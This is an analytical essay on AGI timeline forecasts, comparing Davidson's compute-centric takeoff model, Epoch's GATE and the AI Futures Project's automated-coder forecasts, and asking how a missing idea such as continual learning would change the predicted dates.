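Two assumptions connect this measure to tasks. The first is that training AGI with the algorithms of 2020 would take about 10^36 operations, some 300 billion times the largest training run Davidson knew of. The second is how much less training partial automation needs. His best guess is that AI able to do 20% of tasks needs ten thousand times fewer operations, or 10^32. The evidence for this gap is thin and includes how test scores rise with the size of language models and how IQ varies with brain size. He considers any factor from ten to a hundred million plausible.

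Suppose effective compute has just reached 10^32.

1. Companies run many copies of the AI on the tasks it can do, and people move to the remaining ones. Davidson expects AI research to be easier to automate than most work. His companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, estimates that research would go about 1.3 times as fast if AI did 20% of its tasks, and 1.8 times as fast if AI did 40%.
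2. The semi-endogenous rule turns this research into efficiency. Each doubling of all the software research done so far yields about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. People alone would add about 25% a year to that total, so efficiency would double every 2.2 years. With 1.8 times as much research each year, it doubles in about 1.2 years at first.
3. Hardware research speeds up as well, and each doubling of its total yields about five doublings of the computation a dollar buys. AI also makes the economy larger, which pays for more chips.
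4. The next large training run has more chips and better algorithms. It produces an AI that can do more of the tasks, and the loop starts again.

Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the boost fades unless AI keeps taking over new tasks. In the model, investors "wake up" and spend more once AI can do 6% of tasks, after which the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a limit.

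With Davidson's best guesses, the step from 20% to 100% takes 5 years. The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives 14 years for the same case without AI labour. His best guesses put AGI in 2044, or about five years earlier if an AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer. He also ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges. The median date for AGI was 2043, with a 10% chance that it arrives by about 2030 and a 20% chance that it arrives after 2070.

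### What newer data do to the date

Davidson deliberately assumed slow progress in algorithms, with efficiency doubling only every 2.5 years. Without AI labour, effective compute in his simplest calculation grows by 0.4 to 0.7 factors of ten a year. If training compute instead grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows by almost 1.1 factors of ten a year. Starting from the 3 × 10^24 operations of the largest run he mentions in 2023, it would reach 10^36 around 2034 without any help from AI. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, it would reach 10^36 around 2030.

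Training compute probably can't grow that fast for so long. If it stopped growing in 2030 and efficiency kept tripling each year, effective compute would be near 10^32 in 2030 and would reach 10^36 around 2038. In Davidson's simulations, AI labour cuts the time needed to go from 20% to 100% by a factor of about 2.5. Cutting the wait after 2030 by the same factor would put the date at around 2033.

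These figures bring the date forward by about a decade, but they do not test the 10^36 requirement, which matters just as much. When Davidson lowered his median requirement to about 10^31, the median date fell from 2043 to 2034. Efficiency gains on language models may also overstate progress towards AGI, especially when they come from cleaner training text.

### What GATE adds

Davidson admits that his assumptions about investment are crude, because nobody in the model decides whether spending is worthwhile. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner makes that decision, dividing the world's output among consumption, chips, AI research and other capital to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

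The model has three linked parts. The first turns investment into effective compute. The second turns effective compute into a share of automated tasks and a number of "digital workers" to do them. The third calculates how much the economy produces, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. Expanding too quickly is costly, so the planner can't build all the data centres at once. With median parameters, the model reaches full automation in about 2034.

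Users can also switch on uncertainty about how much compute automation requires, in which case investors revise their beliefs as they see results. This could matter a lot if an idea is missing, because years of disappointing results might reduce funding for bigger training runs and for the search itself. In Davidson's model, spending keeps rising after the wake-up regardless of what investors learn.

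### A missing idea as a larger compute requirement

Neither date is a forecast for the missing-idea case. Davidson says that in his framework developers reach AGI by scaling and improving approaches within the current paradigm, not by discovering new ones. His 2043 date therefore belongs in the F_present term of the weighted sum at the start. Cotra's earlier model did allow some probability that no amount of compute would be enough with 2020 algorithms.

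A forecaster can still try to put the idea into the model, most simply by raising the requirement, as if the idea were worth a certain factor in efficiency. Davidson's published runs show the effect of raising it. For comparison, the table includes Cotra's model, which has no AI labour and a somewhat easier endpoint.

| Operations needed for AGI | Operations needed for 20% of tasks | Cotra's model | Davidson's model |
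|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 10^30 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 10^32 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 10^33 | 2062 | 2050 |

In Davidson's model, making the requirement a million times larger delays AGI by only 12 years. Exponential growth covers each factor of ten in a year or two, and AI labour further reduces the time needed for the later factors.

This treatment suits an idea like the transformer, which let developers reach a given performance with much less compute. It doesn't suit an idea that scaling can't replace, such as one that closes the gap in sample efficiency. No finite requirement represents that kind of idea, so the model always produces a date that is too early or at least unfounded.

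### A missing idea as a wider gap

Perhaps present methods can automate much of the work, and the missing idea is needed only for the rest. In the model, this widens the gap between 20% and 100% automation, and the effect on the date depends on which end of the gap moves.

If the requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do 100% makes AGI come sooner, because the 20% AI arrives earlier and can help for longer. In Davidson's companion post, making the step from 20% to 100% two years longer brings AGI forward by three years.

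Someone who believes in a missing idea would more naturally keep the 20% point fixed and raise the final requirement. Raising it to 10^39 while the 20% point stays at 10^32 adds three factors of ten to the climb. At 0.4 factors of ten a year, the extra climb takes 7.5 years without AI labour, or about three years if AI again makes it 2.5 times as fast.

The model derives the whole curve from the size of the gap, and the *Takeoff speeds report* sets the distance from 1% to 20% of tasks at half the distance from 20% to 100%. Widening the gap from four factors of ten to seven therefore lowers the requirement for the first 1% of tasks from 10^30 to about 10^28.5. A sceptic who widens the gap because they think the hardest tasks are harder than Davidson does also unintentionally makes the easiest tasks easier and brings the investment boom forward in the model.

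Davidson thinks AGI will probably arrive before 2060 unless the requirement is very large and the gap is narrow. Applied to a missing idea, the model predicts a long wait only if AI needs the idea before it can help much with research. If AI can do most research without the idea, the model predicts a much shorter delay.

### A missing idea as a task that stays unautomated

The third option is to assume that AI can't do some task at all until somebody finds the idea. Suppose AI does a share x of research tasks, with unlimited copies, and people do the rest. If extra work on the automated tasks can't substitute for work on the rest, research goes at most 1/(1 − x) times as fast as it would without AI, as in the earlier formula for partial automation. Davidson's best guess is that it partly can, which raises the limit to 1/(1 − x)^3.

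The table applies both limits to the 13.5-year median wait from the opening examples, assuming that AI reaches the limit immediately and that the hazard rate rises in proportion.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Limit if nothing makes up for the rest | Median wait | Limit with Davidson's best guess | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6.8 years | 8 | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 5 | 2.7 years | 125 | 6 weeks |
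| 90% | 10 | 1.4 years | 1,000 | 5 days |

The waits of weeks or days aren't credible, because experiments alone would take longer, and Davidson's model does treat compute for experiments as a separate bottleneck. But the table shows how much the wait depends on whether research can work around the missing task. In the simplest version of the model, research effort is L^(1−f) · C^f, where L is human labour, C is AI labour and f is the automated share. More AI labour can then raise effort without limit as long as somebody does the remaining tasks, but effort falls to zero if nobody does them.

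Both limits in the table also depend on people moving to the unautomated task and being good at it. In Davidson's model, they do so at once. If the task is conceiving new learning algorithms, and programmers whose work AI has taken over can't help with it, each limit shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 − x). With 80% of tasks automated, Davidson's limit then falls from 125 to 25. The stricter limit falls from 5 to 1, so research doesn't speed up at all, however much AI labour there is.

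Where a limit exists, it also stops the feedback loop, because more copies of the AI no longer raise research effort. As ideas get harder to find, growth in efficiency falls back towards the pace set by the number of people doing the remaining task. The model then gives no date for AGI, because one task is never automated. It supplies only the speed-up, so the date has to come from a separate estimate of the hazard rate.

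A task outside research, such as the legal work mentioned at the start, would impose no such limit.

### Can an amount of compute stand for a discovery?

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft argues that measures of algorithmic efficiency can't capture the qualitative advance that chain of thought made over pretrained language models, because it let models do something different instead of the same thing with less compute. The reviewer "wouldn't be shocked" if another trick of this kind led to AGI within a few years, long before the median date in Davidson's model.

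The reviewer also objects to multiplying efficiency by compute, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The reviewer calculates that treating this advantage as fixed while training runs grow from 10^24 to 10^36 operations would underestimate it by a factor of about 150. Three discoveries of that size would increase the error to a factor of several million, enough to cancel most of the delay from even the largest requirement in Davidson's runs.

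Both objections suggest that the model's dates are too late if researchers find the right ideas. But they also make the date depend on when that happens, and a smooth curve of efficiency doesn't show that the wait could be very long and then end abruptly.

Davidson allows for this only outside the model. He gave about a 6% chance to a jump near the human level that equals more than ten years of earlier progress. Mostly because of such jumps, he added about ten percentage points to the chance that AI goes from 20% to 100% of tasks in under a year. He also lists a need for new algorithmic paradigms among the reasons progress might be slower than he predicts. *GATE* similarly concedes that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and leaves out how the value of an improvement varies with scale.

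He has a more direct answer to the worry about a last unautomated task. He used to give more weight to the idea that AI might automate 90% of tasks and then get stuck on the other 10%. He now expects AI that capable to speed up research and attract so much investment that the last 10% would follow fairly soon. This is a good reply for tasks that can be automated with more effective compute. But if the last 10% needs a missing idea, the extra research helps only to the extent that it goes into looking for that idea and that AI can do that kind of research.

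## Models with an automated coder first and an automated researcher second

Davidson divides research into many small tasks, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, divides AI research into two skills. Coding means turning plans for experiments into working programs, and research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. In the organisation's models, AI takes over coding first and taste second. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks any paradigm shifts that AI still needs will start to happen soon after automation has made research much faster.

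### How *AI 2027* calculated its dates

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Part of the forecast behind it extrapolated a trend to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI as productive as a leading company's coding staff would be if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies.

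The other part covered the steps from there to superintelligence. The forecasters estimated how long the existing human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, and how many times faster research would go with the AI available at each milestone. A simulation then raised the speed-up gradually from each milestone's value to the next and added up the calendar time.

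Suppose people alone would need H years, and the speed-up rises from s₁ to s₂. If its logarithm rises in step with progress, the calendar time is

H · (1/s₁ − 1/s₂) / ln(s₂/s₁)

Ten years of human work shrink to about one year if the speed-up rises from 5 to 25.

A missing idea would add human-only time to this calculation. If people would need another 13.5 years to find it, the median in the earlier examples, the step would take 2.3 years instead of one. The missing idea would cause little delay, provided that AI reached the first milestone without it and the speed-up applied fully to the search.

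The scenario itself includes such a discovery. The AI Futures Project has pointed out that continual learning arrives in it in early 2027. With a faster-than-exponential trend, the model's central date for the superhuman coder was January 2027, so the idea and the coder arrive at about the same time. The scenario therefore can't show whether the superhuman coder would have been possible without the idea.

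### From time horizons to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both parts with one simulation. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. The predicted date of this milestone depends mainly on time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, here 80%, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

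The forecasters choose the time horizon they think an automated coder must have. Then they extend the trend in METR's measurements to find how much effective compute that horizon requires. Finally, they calculate how fast effective compute will grow, given that chips and staff probably can't keep increasing at the present pace and that AI already helps with the research.

Nobody knows which horizon to choose. Kokotajlo wondered whether one month would be enough or 100 years would be needed. Going from one month to 100 years is a 1,200-fold increase, or about ten doublings, which take 3.4 years at four months each. METR's measurements don't resolve this, because all of its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. METR (2026) notes that none of its tasks includes back-and-forth with a person, so there is no right answer to what a three-year horizon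 would mean in a job.

The shape of the trend matters even more. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the forecasters expect doublings to get easier as horizons grow. If the first doubling takes a time d and each later one is shorter than the one before by a fraction ε, infinitely many doublings take a total of d/ε. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months when each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and after 80 months when each is 5% shorter. The model measures doublings in effective compute instead of time, but the arithmetic is the same. METR warns that the forecasts are highly sensitive to this acceleration and that there is little data on it.

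Kokotajlo's results are sensitive to the trend he assumes. With his other settings unchanged, a steady exponential trend moves the automated coder's arrival from 2029 to 2034. If he also assumes the recent doubling time of about four months, the arrival date is 2030.

For somebody who thinks an idea is missing, the bigger problem is that a trend can stop. If coding over very long tasks needs continual learning, horizons could keep doubling for years and then level off, and the data before that point would look the same as if the doubling were going to continue.

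### Why the new model gave later dates

With Lifland's central settings, the new model forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model forecast January 2027 with a faster-than-exponential trend and September 2028 with a steady one, so the new date is three to five years later. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year delay as follows.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
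|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder, including diminishing returns | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute counted as an input to research | 1 year |

The two-year item matters most here because it concerns how much an incomplete AI can speed up research. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The forecasters hadn't noticed this assumption, which contradicts the evidence that ideas get harder to find. They had also overestimated how much the AI systems that come before a superhuman coder would help, and about half of that error came from a bug.

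Better modelling changed their dates more than new evidence did, which is a reason to doubt any single date from such a model. However, allowing for diminishing returns makes the model consistent with the growth models described earlier.

### From coding to research taste

The model's second milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that can do all AI research with taste equal to the best human's. How soon it follows the automated coder depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is at that point, and how fast its taste improves.

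Taste matters because the compute available for experiments limits the benefit of faster coding. Better taste lets a company learn more from each experiment it runs. The forecasters therefore expect taste to drive any later intelligence explosion.

They ask whether better taste alone could make progress accelerate, with no extra compute and no further improvement in coding. They call this a taste-only singularity. In a simplified version, it requires the ratio τ/β to be above 1, just as r has to be above 1 when AI speeds up research by running more copies. τ describes how strongly better taste speeds up research as software efficiency grows. It is large if top researchers get much more out of an experiment than typical ones and if AI moves quickly up that range. Each doubling of the research speed-up takes 2^(β/τ − 1) times as long as the one before.

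With Lifland's central settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so there is no taste-only singularity. In this simplified version, τ/β is then about 0.8, not far below the threshold of 1. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, they speed up at least as much as in *AI 2027*, where each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 3.7 years at a ratio of 1.2, but only 1.4 years at a ratio of 0.7. These figures include only taste. In the full model, compute also keeps growing, so progress can stay fast even without a taste-only singularity.

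Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within three years, higher than the model's 43%, partly because companies with plenty of AI labour could turn to research that needs less compute. If superintelligence depends on an idea that is still missing when the coder arrives, somebody would have to find it within those three years for superintelligence to arrive in that time.

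### Where the missing idea goes

None of the model's main parameters represents a missing idea, so Kokotajlo and Lifland considered that possibility outside the model. Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of present methods, because so many have been proved wrong in the last ten years. He makes a partial exception for continual learning and data efficiency. He wouldn't be surprised if AI had come only a small fraction of the way to human level in these, though he also finds it plausible that human level in both is a few years away.

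His main argument is that AI may not need either ability to automate AI research. Much larger versions of present systems, trained on far more varied and much longer tasks, might do almost all of that research. Learning from a fleet of deployed agents could make up for learning slowly from each example. Large collections of notes and regular updates to the model's weights could partly replace continual learning. Research would then speed up and lead to proper ways of giving AI both abilities.

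Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder and a 90th percentile of 2062, which he adjusted by judgement to mid-2032 and 2085. His main reasons were unknown limitations and mistakes in the model, and the possibility that a shortage of suitable training data would slow progress. He had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* forecast, and later thought his adjusted date looked better than the model's. A commenter on *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which answers a blogger's objections to the earlier model, also thinks some hedging against unknown problems is wise, but prefers an imperfect probabilistic model to none.

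The late dates show the effect of this adjustment better than the median does. Lifland's chance that there is still no automated coder falls from 50% in mid-2032 to 10% in 2085, an average fall of 3% a year, compared with about 5% in the unadjusted forecast. His adjusted forecast thus gives a higher chance of progress stalling for decades, as it would if a missing idea were hard to find. He didn't say how much of the adjustment was for that case.

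Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would be no AGI by 2050. Suppose, for illustration, that he saw a 20% chance that an idea was missing and was sure that AGI would otherwise arrive before 2050. If the chance of finding the idea were 5% per year, the chance of no AGI by 2050 would be roughly 6%. If AI tripled the yearly chance from the outset, the chance of no AGI would fall well below 1%. Even if he were certain that an idea was missing, it would be only about 2%. His 6% is therefore more consistent with an idea that is very hard to find, or a search that AI doesn't help much, than with the quick discovery he describes. It may also allow for other obstacles, such as war or regulation.

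### A yearly chance of changing the slope

Kokotajlo also asked whether forecasters should model new paradigms by giving the trend's slope some chance of changing each year. He left the question open, but a simple example shows how this would affect a forecast.

Suppose the trend would reach AGI in ten years, and each year there is a 5% chance that a new paradigm arrives and doubles the slope from then on. If it arrives after x years, where x is less than ten, AGI takes 5 + x/2 years. Under these assumptions, a new paradigm can only bring AGI forward. The median stays at ten years, because there is a 60% chance that no paradigm arrives before then.

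Suppose a missing idea makes the trend go flat after five years, halfway to AGI, and the old slope resumes once somebody finds the idea. If the discovery comes during the first five years, AGI still arrives after ten years. Otherwise it arrives five years after the discovery. The last row of the table assumes that the AI available at the halfway point triples the yearly chance of finding the idea.

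| What a new paradigm does | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Doubles the slope | 6 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Restarts a trend that stopped halfway | 10 years | 18.5 years | 50 years |
| The same, with three times the chance from year 5 | 10 years | 12.8 years | 23 years |

A slope-change term can shorten a forecast if new paradigms are helpful but not required, or lengthen it by decades if they are required. The model's existing trend is closer to the first case, and adding the term might count the same effect twice. Kokotajlo thinks the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 probably comes from companies scaling up reinforcement learning. If so, the measured slope already includes the effect of one change of method.

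Neither the 5% nor the point where the trend stops can be estimated from time horizons. The 5% would have to come from other evidence, such as the time between past changes of method. The stopping point would have to come from a view about which abilities present methods can't supply.

### How the forecasts changed in 2026

In December 2025, Kokotajlo added a year to the model's dates, partly out of caution, which put his median for the automated coder at about 2030. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), he moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

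By August the forecasters had found an alternative to time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate how many times faster AI makes software engineers at leading companies. They subtract one, so that no help counts as zero, and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the current coding speed-up at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the speed-up of an automated coder at 20. The remainder then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an automated coder is May 2028.

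The starting value for the coding speed-up is very uncertain. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported about 4. With Kokotajlo's doubling time and a starting value of 1.04, the automated coder arrives in the spring of 2030. With a starting value of 4 and the 3.5-month doubling time that the surveys suggest after a correction, it arrives in May 2027. The range is fairly narrow because exponential growth quickly makes up for a low start, so it would not hold if the growth stopped.

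The three forecasters combined this method with time horizons and a projection of AI revenue, and found that all three methods gave similar dates. Their forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

| Automated coder, forecasts of August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Average chance per year after the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 49% |
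| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 7% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 4% |

The last column gives the average yearly chance between the median and the 90th percentile. The medians are about two years apart, but the 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Kokotajlo's forecast allows only a small chance that a missing idea blocks the automated coder, while Lifland's allows a considerable one. The AI Futures Project attributes much of the disagreement to intuition. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents is leading to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, and Lifland expects it to take longer.

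In November a METR report on Anthropic changed their forecasts much more. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

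All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI.

Several simple extrapolations support the new dates. If research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in July or September 2027. Extrapolating from Anthropic's record of how much research it has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating from the growth in its staff's reported productivity gives mid-2028.

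The forecasters also took the old model's simulations and kept only those in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. The median date for the superhuman AI researcher in these was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later, because AI's contribution grew less steeply in the remaining simulations than in most of those that had passed the first filter.

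Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model has the right structure, but the forecasters say they don't yet know why the model was wrong. The simulations that remain after filtering come from the far end of the model's range. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, a strong claim that somebody could check directly. No simulation contains a missing idea, so filtering can't make one look more or less likely.

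The report is hard to assess. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He broadly accepts the report, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

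### Can coding and taste come first?

Kokotajlo's claim about paradigm shifts depends on AI automating most research before anybody finds the missing idea. To see how much this matters, suppose an automated coder is two years away and triples the pace of research, and a superhuman AI researcher is four years away and raises the pace to ten times today's. If AI can't reach one of these milestones without the idea, research stays at the previous pace until somebody finds it. The table applies these assumptions to a search with a median of 13.5 years and a 90th percentile of 45 years at today's pace.

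| First milestone that needs the idea | Median wait for the idea | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 13.5 years | 45 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 5.8 years | 16 years |
| Neither | 4.6 years | 7.7 years |

The automated coder accounts for most of the reduction in the median. Automating research taste as well makes little difference to the median but halves the 90th percentile. A threefold speed-up is not enough to bring the median discovery within a year of the automated coder. Research would have to go about 11.5 times as fast as today.

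There is fairly good evidence that AI can automate coding without the missing idea. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete, half the time, some software tasks that would take people years or decades, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs little new thinking. At 90% reliability, the task length it forecasts is closer to hours or days. This supports the AI Futures Model's order, in which AI automates coding before research taste, but it also suggests that the gap between the two could be wide.

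Work inside companies is less tidy than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data on real research tasks to report that the length of task AI completes with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. If these tasks are more like an AI company's daily work than METR's are, the automated coder may be further off than METR's time horizons suggest, whether or not an idea is missing.

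There is less evidence that AI can acquire taste without the missing idea. The forecasters based their estimate of how quickly taste would improve on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on a variety of measures. This is sensible if taste is like the abilities measured. But part of taste is learning from the results of experiments, and if the missing idea concerns learning from few examples, progress in abilities that present methods could supply is a poor guide to progress in taste. AI might then remain at the automated coder stage for a long time, as in the table's second row.

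AI could also reach the level of a superhuman AI researcher and still lack something it needs for other work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the AI Futures Model treats the step from there to general expertise as just another milestone of AI research. People who expect long timelines often dispute that step, for example because AI would need data from fields where data are slow to collect. METR's report covers only the automation of AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. If the obstacle is a missing idea about learning, a superhuman AI researcher should find the idea fairly quickly, because by definition it does research as well as the best humans, and it probably works much faster. Better research helps less if the obstacle is slow data collection in the outside world.

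Tadepalli also thinks that growth in experiment compute probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration, which would make the speed-up from AI smaller than 1.7. Even if 1.7 is right, it may not apply to the search for a missing idea. According to Mother Jones, METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, and such scores can rise twice as fast just because companies are improving existing methods twice as fast. Anthropic's test scores would look the same whether the search sped up by the full factor of 1.7, which would cut the 13.5-year median to about 8 years, or didn't speed up at all, which would leave the median unchanged.

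## Whether an AI can help find an ability it lacks

AI could speed up work on existing methods and still contribute little to the search for a missing idea, because the search may depend on the ability AI lacks. Suppose people need a new method before they can build AI that invents new methods. Until they find it, every AI system lacks that ability, even one that writes all of a company's code. Inventing methods may also be the slow part of the search. If so, AI speeds up only the other parts, and the slow part continues at the pace of the people who do it. Running more copies of the AI doesn't help, because they all lack the same ability.

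How much this matters depends on how much of the search is invention. The table shows how the 13.5-year median from the earlier examples would change if AI did the rest of the search ten times as fast.

| Share of the search that is invention | Speed-up of the whole search | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1.8 | 7.4 years |
| 80% | 1.2 | 11 years |
| 100% | 1 | 13.5 years |

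Lacking an ability doesn't logically prevent an AI from helping to find it. Engineers built aeroplanes without being able to fly themselves, and evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, although it needed millions of years and a whole planet. Anyone who argues that AI can't help therefore has to identify what it lacks and explain why the search needs it.

### Two accounts of what is missing

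Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety and brain algorithms, thinks language models are the wrong kind of learning algorithm and that the missing idea is the human cortex's algorithm or something like it. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes the cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units, as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The same design lets one person farm and another build rockets. Nobody knows how the algorithm works. There are dozens of theories, but the simulations based on them are toy models with no practical use.

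He expects language models to help find it only in the way that Google and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, already help researchers. He thinks progress depends on people trying out new kinds of learning on toy models and publishing the results. He still guesses that the new kind of AI will probably arrive within 5 to 25 years, so someone can reject the argument that AI will speed up the search and still expect a fairly short wait.

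Rapid progress in language models doesn't count against this view. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to his 2023 post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, comparing language models to chess engines. Each new version of Stockfish easily beats the last, but none is any closer to doing other kinds of work. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things while always being bad at others that matter.

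Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also writes about AI risk, thinks AI lacks something closer to invention itself. Writing under the name TsviBT (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he says that language models don't understand things deeply. By this he means being able to find new examples of an idea, reshape the idea to fit new facts and work out what follows from it. When a commenter asked for tests, he named three things he didn't expect AI to do soon:

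- invent many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting as those people invent
- do insightful science on its own
- match current language models with 300 times less training data

One useful new concept wouldn't change his mind. He points out that a short program could already print a long list of new mathematical definitions by combining properties, and some of them would probably be useful. He would be much more worried by a model that produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often.

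In 2023 Benson-Tilsen estimated a 3% to 10% chance of AGI within roughly 10 to 15 years, and he later wrote that he still basically held these views. If the yearly chance is constant, his estimate implies 0.2% to 1% a year, far below the 5% in the earlier examples. Even if AI tripled the 1% yearly chance, the chance over ten years would rise only from 10% to 27%.

His account makes the circularity objection stronger than Byrnes's does. If AI can't form good new concepts, and the missing idea is one, AI can't do the central part of the search. But if AI's only weakness is that it learns too slowly from each example, it might still find a better way to learn.

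### Can notes replace learning?

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that continual learning requires changes to a model's weights. Suppose developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training data, then give the trained model several linear algebra textbooks to consult. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

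His reason is that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and produces each in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. The concepts of linear algebra build on one another. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires understanding matrices and how to multiply them. Byrnes thinks there are too few layers to build up these concepts within one pass. The weights are the same on the next pass, so the model has to start again. A student who spends weeks with the same books changes the connections in her brain, and sentences that were gibberish at first begin to make sense.

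One commenter replied that a model can write explanations for itself as it works, so that later passes can start from them instead of working everything out again. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations that it finds easy to use, and to notice when it is confused. Byrnes answered that these explanations are just more pages of textbook, which the model still has to understand in a single pass. Nobody had run the experiment, and his other evidence is indirect. For instance, he points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, as one would expect if models gained most of their understanding from it.

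The same commenter also replied that AI research may not require new concepts on the scale of linear algebra, and this reply matters more for forecasting. Statistics, deep learning and the other relevant fields are already well developed, and many easy improvements remain. This is a good reason to expect AI to automate much of AI research. But that automation shortens the wait for the missing idea only if the idea is also a short step from what researchers already know. The transformer was a short step because attention was already known, but the cortex's algorithm may be a longer one.

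### How an incomplete AI could still help

AI can most reliably help by building and testing ideas that people already have. Suppose a researcher thinks of twelve ideas a year worth trying but has time for only four. If AI makes each trial three times as fast, she can try all twelve. Speeding up trials further helps only if she thinks of more ideas, although surprising results may well suggest some. The benefit is less than threefold if she was already choosing well. If her best four ideas account for half the total chance of success, trying all twelve only doubles her chance.

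AI can also look for neglected ideas in old papers and try new combinations of them. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post argued that when a field has many new parts, people can find simple and revealing experiments by intuition, without deep understanding. AI research had many such parts in 2023. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this wave of progress was special, but not that it was clearly leading to AGI. Another commenter thought that creativity is mostly combining concepts, and that very clever people do this faster, have better building blocks and search more efficiently.

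Two hundred known techniques can be combined in threes in about 1.3 million ways, and an AI that can list every combination still needs a way to tell which are worth trying. Brain research presents the same difficulty. Byrnes expects that once people understand in outline how the brain works, they will quickly be able to use the details in 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. AI could search those papers now, but without the outline it would be hard to know which details matter.

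If a computer can score the results, AI can search without good judgement. A program proposes many variations, tests each one, keeps the best and starts again from those. In mathematics, software such as Lean can check a formal proof, so an AI can make many bad attempts for each good one. A new way of learning could also be scored, for example by how well a model predicts text after training on a fixed amount of data.

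This kind of search works best when partial progress improves the score. Participants in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* disagreed about whether it would. One argued that because evolution proceeds by small changes, the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were useful on their own. A search that rewarded small improvements might then find them one by one, though he granted that a single innovation could account for most of the value. Another replied that engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but somebody who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that works until the last part is in place.

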